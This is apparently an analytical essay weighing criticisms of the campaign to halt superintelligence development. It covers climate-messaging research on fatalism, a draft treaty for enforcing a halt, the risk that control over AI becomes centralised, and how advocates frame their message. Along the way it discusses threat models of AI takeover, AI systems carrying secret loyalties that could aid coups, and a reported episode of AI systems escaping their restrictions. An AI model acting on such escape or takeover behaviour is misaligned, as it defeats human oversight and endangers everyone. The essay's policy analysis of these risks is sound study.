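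Online discussion gives a bleaker impression. *Intersection Between Eco-Anxiety and Lexical Labels* (2025), a study of Spanish-language digital media, classed 29 per cent of users' responses as catastrophic or fatalistic. People who post about climate anxiety are not representative of the public, so this figure does not show how common fatalism is. Many of the posts came from young activists, which suggests that people can write that there is no future and still campaign on climate change.

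Fatalists seem to do less about climate change on the whole. In two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, those who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or pay to address it, while those who thought it dangerous were more willing. This supports the last step in MacAskill's reasoning, from hopelessness to inaction, but it doesn't show what caused the hopelessness. Someone who doesn't want to pay higher fuel taxes may find it convenient to believe that the problem can't be solved. Distrust of government could also cause both fatalism and reluctance to pay.

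The kind of doubt matters too. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes research that separated "constructive doubt", such as thinking that most people are unwilling to act, from "fatalistic doubt", such as thinking that humans cannot affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature". People with constructive doubt or constructive hope were more likely to support climate policies and take political action. People with fatalistic doubt were less likely to do either.

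MacAskill's imagined defeatist thinks that a ban would work but that governments will never agree to one. This doubt is about other people's willingness, so it is closer to the constructive kind. It is also more absolute than the survey statement that most people won't act, which leaves room to persuade them. A survey about AI could ask about both versions to find out which is more common.

Studies of emotion find a similar split. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* (2026) surveyed 418 people in Britain and found that support for climate policies was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. Neither feeling predicted how many pages people completed in a tree-planting task. A survey of about 2,300 people in the United States and six European countries found that people with stronger negative emotions about climate change did more for the environment, as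 earlier research had also found. These findings don't show that campaigners can make people more active by upsetting them, because people who care most about the climate are likely to be both upset and active.

The message experiments could miss a cumulative effect, because their control groups had also lived through decades of alarming climate news. If that news had made a tenth of the public fatalistic, the fatalists would have been spread evenly across the groups, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the change. The experiments measure the effect of one more frightening message, whereas MacAskill's claim is about the combined effect of all such messages.

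### The quarrel over "doomism"

People who communicate about climate change have argued for years over whether alarming messages backfire. In 2019, David Wallace-Wells published *The Uninhabitable Earth*, a book about the suffering climate change will cause if humanity does not deal with it. The climate scientist Michael Mann has warned that "doomerism" demoralises the public, and Hannah Ritchie called her more hopeful book *Not the End of the World*.

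*Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action*, a Scientific American article by the researchers who ran the 63-country experiment, concludes that Wallace-Wells was right to write as he did, because frightening messages get people to spread the word, and that Mann and Ritchie were also right, because such messages can discourage people from acting. The second conclusion is too generous to Mann and Ritchie. It rests on the tree-planting result, which would equally imply that inviting people to work together demoralises them.

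Some critics object to how the hopeful side frames the dispute. Gottlieb (2024), in *Hope vs Hopium*, writes that this side celebrates market trends and "woefully insufficient" political victories, while claiming that a growing political force of "doomers" has given up and must lose its platform. He asks whose interests this serves. The label "doomer" can group people who have stopped trying with people who call current climate policy hopelessly inadequate and may want much more of it.

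The argument about AI has the same ambiguity. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional warning that leaves open the possibility that nobody will build it. Yudkowsky's 2022 post about dying with dignity treated survival as unachievable. The frightening message in the 63-country experiment warned of terrors that could happen, so it resembles the book much more than the post. If anything in Yudkowsky's writing produces defeatism, it is more likely to be the post, and the climate experiment provides little evidence about the post's effects.

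### How climate change became a partisan issue

Critics of the halt campaign could also point out that American opinion on climate change divided by party while scientific agreement grew. Feinberg and Willer noted that belief in global warming had stagnated or fallen in the United States even as the evidence mounted, and they partly blamed dire messages. If they were right, campaigners who talk about extinction could be having the same effect on public opinion about AI.

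The 63-country data offer some support for this. In the control group, the more liberal half of participants scored 70.5 on support for climate policies and the more conservative half 67.1. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found that a few minutes spent reading the frightening message widened this 3.4-point gap by 1.7 points, or half. The estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 3.33. The frightening message was also the only one of 11 that clearly affected the two sides' policy support differently. Even if none of the messages had such an effect, 11 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would have about a 43 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

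Another explanation is that people follow their party. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues cite experiments in Australia in which making conservatives' political identity salient made them less likely to believe in human-caused climate change or support climate policies, even without more frightening warnings about the climate. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* (2026), a study of eight countries, found that politicians were more divided than citizens. We would expect this if voters were taking their cue from politicians, but it may also be that people with strong ideologies are more likely to go into politics.

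A third possibility is that conservatives come to doubt climate change because they dislike the proposed remedies, such as carbon taxes and regulation. Results from the tree-planting task hint at this. Conservatives in the control group believed in climate change less than liberals did (74.2 against 80.7) but planted about as many trees (5.09 against 5.02). Most of the climate messages then reduced the number that conservatives planted. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suggest that conservatives do less for the environment when the action is presented as a solution to climate change. However, everyone, including the control group, had read in the instructions that planting trees was one of the best ways to combat climate change, so this framing cannot fully explain why the messages reduced planting.

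These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about AI. If frightening messages caused the division, a campaign about extinction should already have begun to split the public, but the 2026 surveys and focus groups have found little sign of this. If party leaders caused it, President Trump's refusal to slow AI down is more likely to divide the public than anything in the book. As a remedy, a halt would be less divisive than a carbon tax if voters see it as a restriction on a few unpopular companies, but more divisive if they come to see it as world government.

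### From climate change to a global halt

No climate experiment tested the message MacAskill is worried about, which is the biggest gap in the comparison. In the 63-country experiment, researchers had participants read about terrible consequences, then offered them a small remedy and told them it was a good one. They did not tell participants that only a worldwide ban on fossil fuels would help and that trees, solar panels and carbon taxes were a waste of time. That message might well have discouraged more people, so the lack of a clear backfire in the climate research is only modest reassurance for campaigners who dismiss most other safety measures.

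Climate harm also grows with the amount of warming. If the world misses a target of 2 degrees and warms by 2.3, it is still better off than at 2.6, and everyone who helped can take some credit. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an all-or-nothing outcome. In the discussion under Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill said that their view came closer than his to putting all of humanity's eggs in one basket. People who see no value in partial success have more reason to give up when full success looks unlikely, so this difference strengthens his worry.

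A campaign for a halt can do some good without securing a permanent one. Even if the book is right, a treaty that collapsed after five years would have given some eight billion people up to five more years of life each. A campaign can also make visible progress before any treaty, such as a law on monitoring chips. If Hornsey and Fielding are right, visible progress does not always help motivation. Climate campaigners have to worry that good news will make their supporters relax, but this is less likely when supporters think that anything short of a halt leaves them all at risk.

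Another difference is that the tree-planting task measures a private act, and Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to collective action such as advocacy or voting. People may also feel a kind of despair that is specific to private acts. In the philosophical paper *Climate Change*, McKinnon discusses people who despair because they believe cutting their own emissions makes no difference, and argues that the judgements behind this despair are unsound. A halt needs political support and people who will spread the message, rather than millions of people changing how they live. On those two outcomes, the frightening climate message did no harm on average and increased sharing considerably, which weakens MacAskill's worry.

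Agreeing with a policy in a survey takes no effort, and sharing a post takes very little. Campaigners also need people to phone politicians, go to meetings and keep doing so for years. The tree-planting task was the only one of the four outcomes that required real effort, and it was the one where people did less. That result may still be relevant to politics even though the task involved trees, but the time people had already spent on the survey is a good alternative explanation for it.

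Opinion about AI is also less settled than opinion about climate change, which could help or hurt the campaign. The frightening message reduced policy support only among people with low or moderate belief in climate change. If more of the public is undecided about AI takeover, more people may react the same way. But undecided people are also easier to convince of the danger. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, while the climate message could hardly raise belief that was already close to 86 out of 100.

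Someone hearing about superintelligence for the first time has not heard 30 years of warnings about it or seen summits fail, as many people have with climate change. One message about AI is a much larger share of what that person has heard on the subject, so it could have a larger effect than one more climate message, in either direction. With AI, unlike climate change, researchers can also still start tracking fatalism while many people have never heard of the halt campaign, and see whether it grows faster among those who later hear of it.

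## Centralisation: concentrating control over AI in order to stop or manage it

A government that believes the warnings about AI may respond in a harmful way, such as the intense centralisation that MacAskill feared. A halt campaign could contribute to that if it succeeds, because somebody would need a great deal of power to enforce the halt. If it only partly succeeds, governments that believe in superintelligence but refuse to stop might merge the companies' work into one project, or restrict the companies while their own armed forces continue the work.

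### What enforcing a halt would take

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out what enforcement might involve. They drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. They admit that the political will for it does not exist yet, and suggest building up to it in stages.

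The treaty would limit how much computation a developer can use to train an AI system, counted in arithmetic operations. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone using more than 10²² would need permission. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so developers could not legally repeat work they had already done. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system.

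To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. They would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, electricity consumption, intelligence and tip-offs, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or equivalent computing power, outside a monitored facility. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the upper limit, so a hidden one would not be much of a threat at first.

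A developer who wanted to train a system between the two limits would have to show inspectors all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an official list. The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. There could be exceptions for areas such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medical technology.

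Countries outside the treaty would not get AI chips. If the coalition caught anyone working towards superintelligence, it would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse some of these powers, particularly the concentration of chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. But the powers are mostly preventive. A council that can only forbid large training runs does not own a powerful AI system, and a would-be dictator cannot use superhuman AI to seize power if nobody has built any. A complete halt should therefore make the most extreme kind of human takeover less likely while it lasts. Governments could still misuse the surveillance, since officials who read a researcher's messages to look for banned work can also look for dissent, and existing AI systems would help them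 do so.

Gathering AI chips in a few buildings makes them easier to inspect, but also easier for the local government to seize. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a country that openly broke the treaty might build superintelligence quickly. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the chip factories, but everyone would then lose the use of today's AI.

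### Why enforcement gets harder every year

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the amount needed halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If the leading project stops and a rival with a fraction *f* of its compute continues, the rival catches up once better methods make up for its smaller supply of chips. This takes *T* × log₂(1/*f*), where *T* is the halving time.

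| How fast the computation needed falls | Years for a rival with 10% of the leader's compute to catch up | Years for a rival with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Halves every 5 months | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Falls sixfold every year | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The sixfold rate is just beyond the fast end of the estimate, but AI systems that do AI research might reach it. A halt would probably slow progress, because fewer people would be looking for better methods and they would have less compute for experiments. If gains slowed to a third of their usual pace, a rival with 10 per cent of the leader's compute would need 6.6 years instead of 2.2 to catch up. Even then, it would only have reached the point where the leader stopped, which governments would presumably have chosen because it was not yet catastrophic.

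The same trend weakens the limit on small clusters. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year. After three years, 16 chips could do in 27 days what takes them two years now. Governments would have to keep lowering the permitted number of chips until the limit reached ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those, and they prefer to restrict the research.

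Restricting AI research means watching people, who are harder to keep track of than data centres. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for many years despite a treaty banning it. He thinks that to be highly confident nobody is doing secret AI research, governments would need a surveillance apparatus that is "extremely scary" in itself. In his view, controls on compute could probably hold off the danger for at least a few years, but research may be too hard to restrict for a halt to last decades.

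The danger from enforcement therefore depends heavily on how long the halt has to last. A three-year halt could rely mainly on counting chips, but a thirty-year halt would probably require permanent surveillance of researchers in many countries. Yudkowsky and Soares expect to need a very long delay.

The treaty's safeguards against abuse also make it harder to update. The United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body that runs it. The head of that body could lower the limits immediately if waiting was dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. These checks stop one official from gathering power, but they also allow either government to weaken the treaty by blocking updates. The obvious remedy is to give an official permanent authority to tighten the rules, which would centralise control further.

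### Who decides what is safe

Many campaigners want development to resume eventually, so someone has to decide what is safe enough to build. Within one country, that decision need not concentrate control over AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers do not have to show their designs to competitors. Carlsmith thinks an AI regulator could work similarly, with each company submitting evidence that its next system is safe.

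He sees no neutral party that could play this role between rival countries. Suppose an American company asks an international body for permission to train a new system. The staff need to see how the system works, and some of them are Chinese or may secretly work for China. The United States would assume that the company's methods would leak and that any hidden Chinese project would use them. China would be just as suspicious if one of its companies applied. Each leak would also help hidden projects catch up sooner.

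The rivals could respond by sharing their secrets freely or by merging their work into one project. Either way, the leading country would give up its advantage, so it has the strongest reason to refuse. If the countries merged their work, the people who decide what is safe would also control the most powerful AI, a problem that domestic regulation avoids. Carlsmith mentions possible ways around this, such as having AI systems help evaluate the evidence, but doesn't claim that any would work.

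They could also approve almost nothing new. The draft treaty comes close to this, since developers could use only listed methods for any substantial training. But this only postpones the problem. One condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions is the creation of a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Their plan might therefore end in something like the centralised project MacAskill fears, though only after years of preparation. FLI's Statement has the same problem, because its prohibition could also be lifted, on the condition that scientists agree.

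The strictest halt would concentrate control over advanced AI the least while it lasted, because nobody would have such systems. This is a problem for anyone who wants a moderate halt, because letting safety research continue requires someone to supervise powerful systems, and rivals who don't trust each other may agree to do that only jointly.

### Racing or a global authority

Dean Ball raised the problem of centralisation when he attacked the Statement. As Mowshowitz describes the argument, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless the whole world coordinates to prevent it, and such coordination would require a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power". Ball thought any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

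Mowshowitz replied that building superintelligence at the first opportunity is not a nice policy to sign either, and that there are other choices. He did not describe one in detail, but he argued that people will not find one if they must endorse a global authority before they can say they oppose racing.

Simeon, another participant, pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power, and said Ball had imagined a needlessly bad trade-off between safety and centralisation. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, compared the Statement to early demands for a ban on child labour, which came before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

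Ball is right about that, partly because a country that bans child labour is not in mortal danger if its neighbour allows it. Arms control is a closer comparison. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, has 191 parties and has not produced a world government. International inspectors check nuclear sites, while individual governments control exports and impose sanctions. This is good evidence that countries can restrict a dangerous technology without giving anyone unchecked global power.

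But nuclear controls have also failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, withdrew and then built them. The world survived these failures. Scher and colleagues want a treaty that never fails, because they think a single superintelligence could kill everyone. Officials could use that standard to justify almost any extension of their powers.

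The nuclear treaty also divides its members into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else. The draft AI treaty has a similar hierarchy, since only the United States and China would start with votes on its governing council. Ball's "unchecked power" is an exaggeration, because each could block the other, but smaller countries would have little protection when the two agreed.

A time limit on the restrictions might help. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, along with transparency rules and oversight divided between independent bodies. The draft treaty would last until the danger had passed. Since its council needs consensus to change anything, either government could presumably keep the restrictions in place after they had stopped serving a purpose. With a sunset clause, either could end them by refusing to renew, even if researchers had not yet made AI safe.

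### Alarm without a halt

A campaign may convince people that superintelligence would be enormously powerful without convincing them not to build it. This has already happened with entrepreneurs. In a February 2015 blog post that Scher and colleagues cite, Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December he helped found OpenAI. Elon Musk, another founder, called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation in 2017 and later started a rival company. He has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen with or without him.

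Yudkowsky's warnings seem to have helped AI laboratories get started. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of his book, mentions that others credit him as an inspiration. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

This is the best evidence that warnings about AI can speed up what they warn against, but it isn't evidence of centralisation. The worried founders started new companies, which increased the number of competing projects. Altman's 2015 post also came long before the present campaign for a halt, and commercial interest in AI was already growing. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014.

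Governments, by contrast, can merge other people's projects or take them over. Several proposals would have them do this to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, notes that such proposals are often modelled on either the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

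Some of these proposals have little to do with fear of AI takeover. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission was worried about Chinese competition, so the halt campaign is hardly to blame for its recommendation.

Other proposals combine a halt with a monopoly. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on everyone else. Miotti founded ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so critics can fairly say that at least one campaigner's proposals have included this kind of centralisation.

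Dario Amodei's 2024 proposal also combined safety with rivalry. A coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy. Carlsmith notes that such a coalition could also enforce restraint for safety, but he is especially worried about plans that achieve restraint through AI-powered military dominance, even by democracies.

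Governments have shown little sign so far in 2026 of forming a single AI project. President Trump signed an accord with six technology companies in September, but it left them as competitors. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief is consistent with the fear that security agencies will take control of AI, but the appointment does not merge any AI projects. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States and China had also agreed to hold talks on superintelligence.

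Campaigners may have influenced the vocabulary. But AI systems had been escaping their restrictions over the preceding summer, which could explain the urgency without the campaign, and rivalry with China explains much of the rest. The United States already saw AI as strategically decisive when it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, five months before FLI's pause letter, and did not need Yudkowsky and Soares to persuade it. To blame the campaign for a future national project, a critic would have to show that officials chose the project because they feared AI takeover, since fear of China could produce the same project without any campaign.

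A government might also accept the campaigners' case for restricting companies but exempt its armed forces. Governments can make such exemptions without any demand for a halt. The European Commission proposed a military exemption from the European Union's AI Act in 2021, two years before the pause letter, and the Act does not apply to systems that member states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

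A halt that exempts the military could pose a greater risk of human takeover than no halt, because only the military would have the most advanced AI. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post predicted that the Statement's conditions would suppress publicly visible AI until secret military work or Chinese progress made it obvious that development had continued. The draft treaty closes this gap on paper by covering training runs by governments as well as companies, but inspectors would find it much harder to enter a military base than a commercial data centre.

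### Why fewer projects could mean more human takeover

Anyone who tries to seize a country by force today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking could do their work instead. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies three risk factors. An AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could gain exclusive access to AI capable of helping a coup. The most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies would also be at risk.

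A merger of AI companies would make secret loyalties and exclusive access more likely. Competing companies have the expertise to notice something wrong with a rival's system and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up with one another, which gives other people access to them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single western project would lack these checks and would be more closely tied to the US government.

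In return, the western projects would no longer be racing each other, which could leave more time for safety. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case for worrying about a single leading project, concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain. Forethought expects the gain from merging to be small, because regulation could restrain several projects, companies sometimes compete to look safer, and China might respond to a merger by speeding up. If the point of merging was to beat China, the US government might also find it harder to pause at the crucial moment. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, and it says nobody should be very confident of the opposite.

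The numbers in this table are invented, but they show what the disagreement depends on. The last two columns add the chance of AI takeover to the chance of human takeover, first counting human takeover as equally bad, then half as bad.

| | AI takeover | Human takeover | Total if equally bad | Total if half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects | 15% | 5% | 20 | 17.5 |
| One project, large safety gain | 10% | 12% | 22 | 16 |
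| One project, small safety gain | 14% | 12% | 26 | 20 |

If merging projects brings a large safety gain, one project is slightly worse than several if human takeover is as bad as AI takeover, and slightly better if human takeover is only half as bad, perhaps because most people would survive under a dictator. The options are equal when human takeover is about 71 per cent as bad. If the safety gain is small, as Forethought expects, several projects are better in both cases. Someone could therefore agree with MacAskill about both kinds of danger but disagree about merging, because they value life under a permanent dictatorship differently.

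A human takeover may also lead to an AI takeover. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and cannot easily use other humans to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. Suppose a fifth of the extra human takeovers in the table's second row ended this way. One project would then be better than several only if human takeover was less than about 64 per cent as bad as AI takeover.

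Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power even more. If a private company builds superintelligence that obeys it, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control the most powerful technology in existence. Work from MacAskill's own organisation, Forethought, supports them. *AGI and World Government* says the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next for the world if AI then improves itself very quickly. *How to make the future better* adds that human labour would soon be worthless, that whoever spent most on computing would have the best cognitive abilities, and that one person could in principle command an army and economy of machines.

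This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to leave the companies alone, but a weaker one to MacAskill, who would regulate several projects and take precautions against coups. A halt also avoids the problem only while the halt lasts. Carlsmith doubts that extra time helps prevent concentrated power as much as it helps technical safety. He argues that researchers rarely lose technical knowledge during a pause, but the balance of power could easily get worse.

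### The centralisation MacAskill would accept

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill tentatively favours one kind of centralised project, run by a coalition of democracies with at least a temporary monopoly on AGI. Without close competitors, the project could slow down at dangerous moments, and he thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He wants the monopoly partly to gain time, which is also why campaigners want a halt. But his project would begin by accelerating AI development, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than developers would otherwise attempt.

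His model is Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded in the 1960s to run a global satellite communications system. The nine founding members he proposes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight.

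A government that controls superintelligence can easily ignore voting rules. Forethought had asked what would stop a centralised project from disregarding its checks and balances once it became hugely powerful. MacAskill's answer includes physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for all of them. If the technology allowed it, each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted AI system, and unlocking the system would require two-thirds of those countries. These measures could stop a government that had broken the rules, provided they worked and it had not already found a way round them.

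Other safeguards would operate inside the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal audits, a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe independently of the people managing that risk, and prepared responses to an internal power grab. These would help most against plotters within the project and less against a head of state who could dismiss the auditors. Control shared between countries matters more in that case.

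MacAskill thinks such a design is worth working out even if it seems unlikely now, because some event could suddenly change political feeling and leaders might then act quickly. Scher and colleagues give much the same reason for having a treaty ready. The Manhattan Project is the most familiar example of a frightened government building a dangerous technology, and leaders in a hurry may copy it if they have no worked-out alternative.

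## Whether advocates should change the message

Someone can believe a halt is necessary and still accept that demanding one may discourage people, put off donors or lead governments to centralise AI. They could then hide their views, tell the truth with a different emphasis, or leave the campaigning to others.

### Lying, emphasis and silence

Suppose a researcher expects superintelligence to kill everyone. She would be lying if she told a senator that deepfakes were her main worry. But she could honestly spend most of the meeting on mandatory safety tests if she told him that they would help but probably wouldn't be enough. She could also stick to her research and never meet a senator, as long as she answered truthfully when someone asked.

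MacAskill opposes misleading people to prevent defeatism, so he isn't asking Yudkowsky and Soares to sound less worried than they are. He thinks they are wrong and says so in public, and he disliked a suggestion on Twitter that people worried about AI should unite rather than disagree.

Emphasis can mislead people too, and MacAskill's own review is an example. He may have believed everything he wrote, but he wrote mostly about his disagreements with the book, and Bensinger misread his position. A speaker can ask whether listeners would feel deceived if they later learned everything the speaker believes. The senator might feel deceived if the researcher mentioned her doubts about the tests only in passing.

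Alexander thinks the book's plan for enforcing a treaty, which could end in air strikes on a rogue state's data centres, is ordinary arms control. But because hostile critics love to quote that part, he would have said only that governments should follow the standard arms-control playbook. This might stop some readers from thinking of the campaigners as violent, without weakening the demand. But a reader who later learned that this could include air strikes might think the book had hidden them.

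### MIRI's case for bluntness

Some people advise campaigners to talk about job losses, AI-assisted bioterrorism or the water that data centres use, rather than extinction. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons not to do this. When advocates argue for a cause they consider secondary, people notice and stop trusting them. In his experience, people also respond better to honesty. Rules about deepfakes would not stop superintelligence. And there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to stranger ones.

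Soares's evidence for the second reason comes from talking to elected officials since mid-2023. At one dinner, other guests raised AI-assisted terrorism, and an official replied that he was more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, perhaps within three years. Soares adds that friends in policy have spent years talking about problems like bioterrorism and, as far as MIRI can tell, have not achieved anything that would prevent superintelligence.

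The dinner shows that one politician was already more alarmed than the people trying to warn him. But politicians who have dinner with people worried about AI are probably more interested in the subject than most politicians. The complaint about results also applies to blunt campaigning, which has not prevented superintelligence either. Soares admits that he and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in politics.

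The argument from honesty doesn't depend on whether bluntness works. But Soares is answering people who want campaigners to hide their fear of extinction, whereas MacAskill talks openly about AI takeover and recommends different measures. Soares's point about trust gives someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent no reason to demand a halt.

MIRI also argues that policy must rest on the real situation rather than on whatever is safe to say, but experts disagree about what the real situation is. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. An official who listens only to Yudkowsky and Soares will get a misleading idea of what the field believes, even though both are sincere.

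Beliefs about the danger affect which policies seem sensible. Researchers can learn from today's systems and correct some of their mistakes if AI improves gradually, but they may get only one attempt if it leaps suddenly to superintelligence. A public that accepts the wrong account could therefore demand policies that don't fit the danger. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier says she too worries about superintelligence but rejects the idea that anything that draws attention to the risk must be good.

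### The case for incremental messages

Alexander calls himself a boring moderate and puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 per cent. People in his camp want to keep AI companies honest and transparent, help the responsible ones stay competitive, and study how AI systems come to have goals. They expect to understand the threat better, and to have more public support, when truly dangerous systems are closer. According to Alexander, MIRI thinks this strategy is far too weak for the threat.

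Alexander can honestly ask for incremental measures because he thinks they might work. Someone who shares MIRI's view can support them as better than nothing, but would mislead people by presenting them as a solution.

Alexander noticed that each camp's sincere views coincide with what it considers good publicity. Both camps should be suspicious of this, because it is convenient to find that honesty and effectiveness never conflict. But each may be right about its own audience, since companies and academics may respond better to moderation and the public to bluntness.

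Alexander also has reason to doubt his own judgement about publicity. About fifteen years ago, he gently suggested that writing Harry Potter fan fiction was not the best use of Yudkowsky's time. Hundreds of thousands of people read the story, and Alexander still meets students at MIT who privately admit that it brought them into AI safety.

### Five possible demands

Campaigners have several honest demands to choose from, depending on what they believe.

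| Demand | What it asks for | Whom it might persuade | Side effect it might reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional halt | Stop now, with no set conditions for restarting | People who already dislike AI | Concentrated control of advanced AI, because nobody would have any |
| Conditional prohibition | Stop until superintelligence is shown to be safe and the public agrees | People who want the benefits of AI eventually | Backlash against people who seem to oppose all AI |
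| Ability to stop later | Build the legal and technical means to halt development | People who are unsure how large the risk is | Defeatism, because governments can start now |
| Verified slowdown | The United States and China develop AI slowly and check on each other | Officials who fear losing to China | Centralisation, if many companies take part |
| One measure among many | Pursue a halt alongside tests, security and research | Donors and researchers who do other safety work | Misallocated effort |

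An unconditional halt is the easiest demand to explain, but it offers nothing to someone who wants AI to cure diseases. According to Collier, more mainstream safety organisations think the book's position means rejecting valuable work in favour of policies nobody can implement and that would wreck the world economy.

A conditional prohibition answers part of this objection, but someone has to decide the conditions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts which risks they believe in and which safety methods look most promising. It predicts that they would currently give many contradictory answers, with no clear majority, but that their beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent. Until they do, a condition such as scientific consensus could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely, or tempt politicians to declare a consensus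 that doesn't exist.

The ability to stop later has the widest support among the people in this dispute. MIRI's "off switch" and the brakes that Carlsmith wants governments to build are much the same idea, and MacAskill wants the option too. But a government that has brakes may never use them, or may develop AI faster because it has them. Someone who thinks the danger is close will also want to know what evidence would make the government stop, and whether that evidence would arrive in time.

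Presenting a halt as one measure among many suits MacAskill's beliefs better than MIRI's. As with any weaker demand, governments might then choose the easiest measures and consider the problem solved. Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 50 per cent without a halt and 10 per cent with one, and the chance of a halt is 20 per cent. The overall risk is then 42 per cent. Now suppose a modest law lowers the risk without a halt to 45 per cent, but makes politicians complacent and halves the chance of a halt. The overall risk falls slightly, to 41.5 per cent. If the law instead reduces the chance of a halt to 5 per cent, the overall risk rises to about 43 per cent. A modest law could also make a halt more likely, for example by setting up the inspectors that a halt would need.

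### The verified slowdown

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 9 July 2026) describes Plan A, "the least bad plan we currently know of". In this year-by-year story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Companies continue to improve AI slowly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The deal relies on openness. AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the plan, wants all AI research made public so governments can see what is happening and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that companies should be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Each side would also leave its compute vulnerable, so the other could destroy it if the deal failed.

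The slowdown is meant to reduce both the risk of AI takeover and the risk of a few people controlling superintelligence. It would also allow more prosperity than a halt. Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth as roughly doubling every year during the slowdown, and Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

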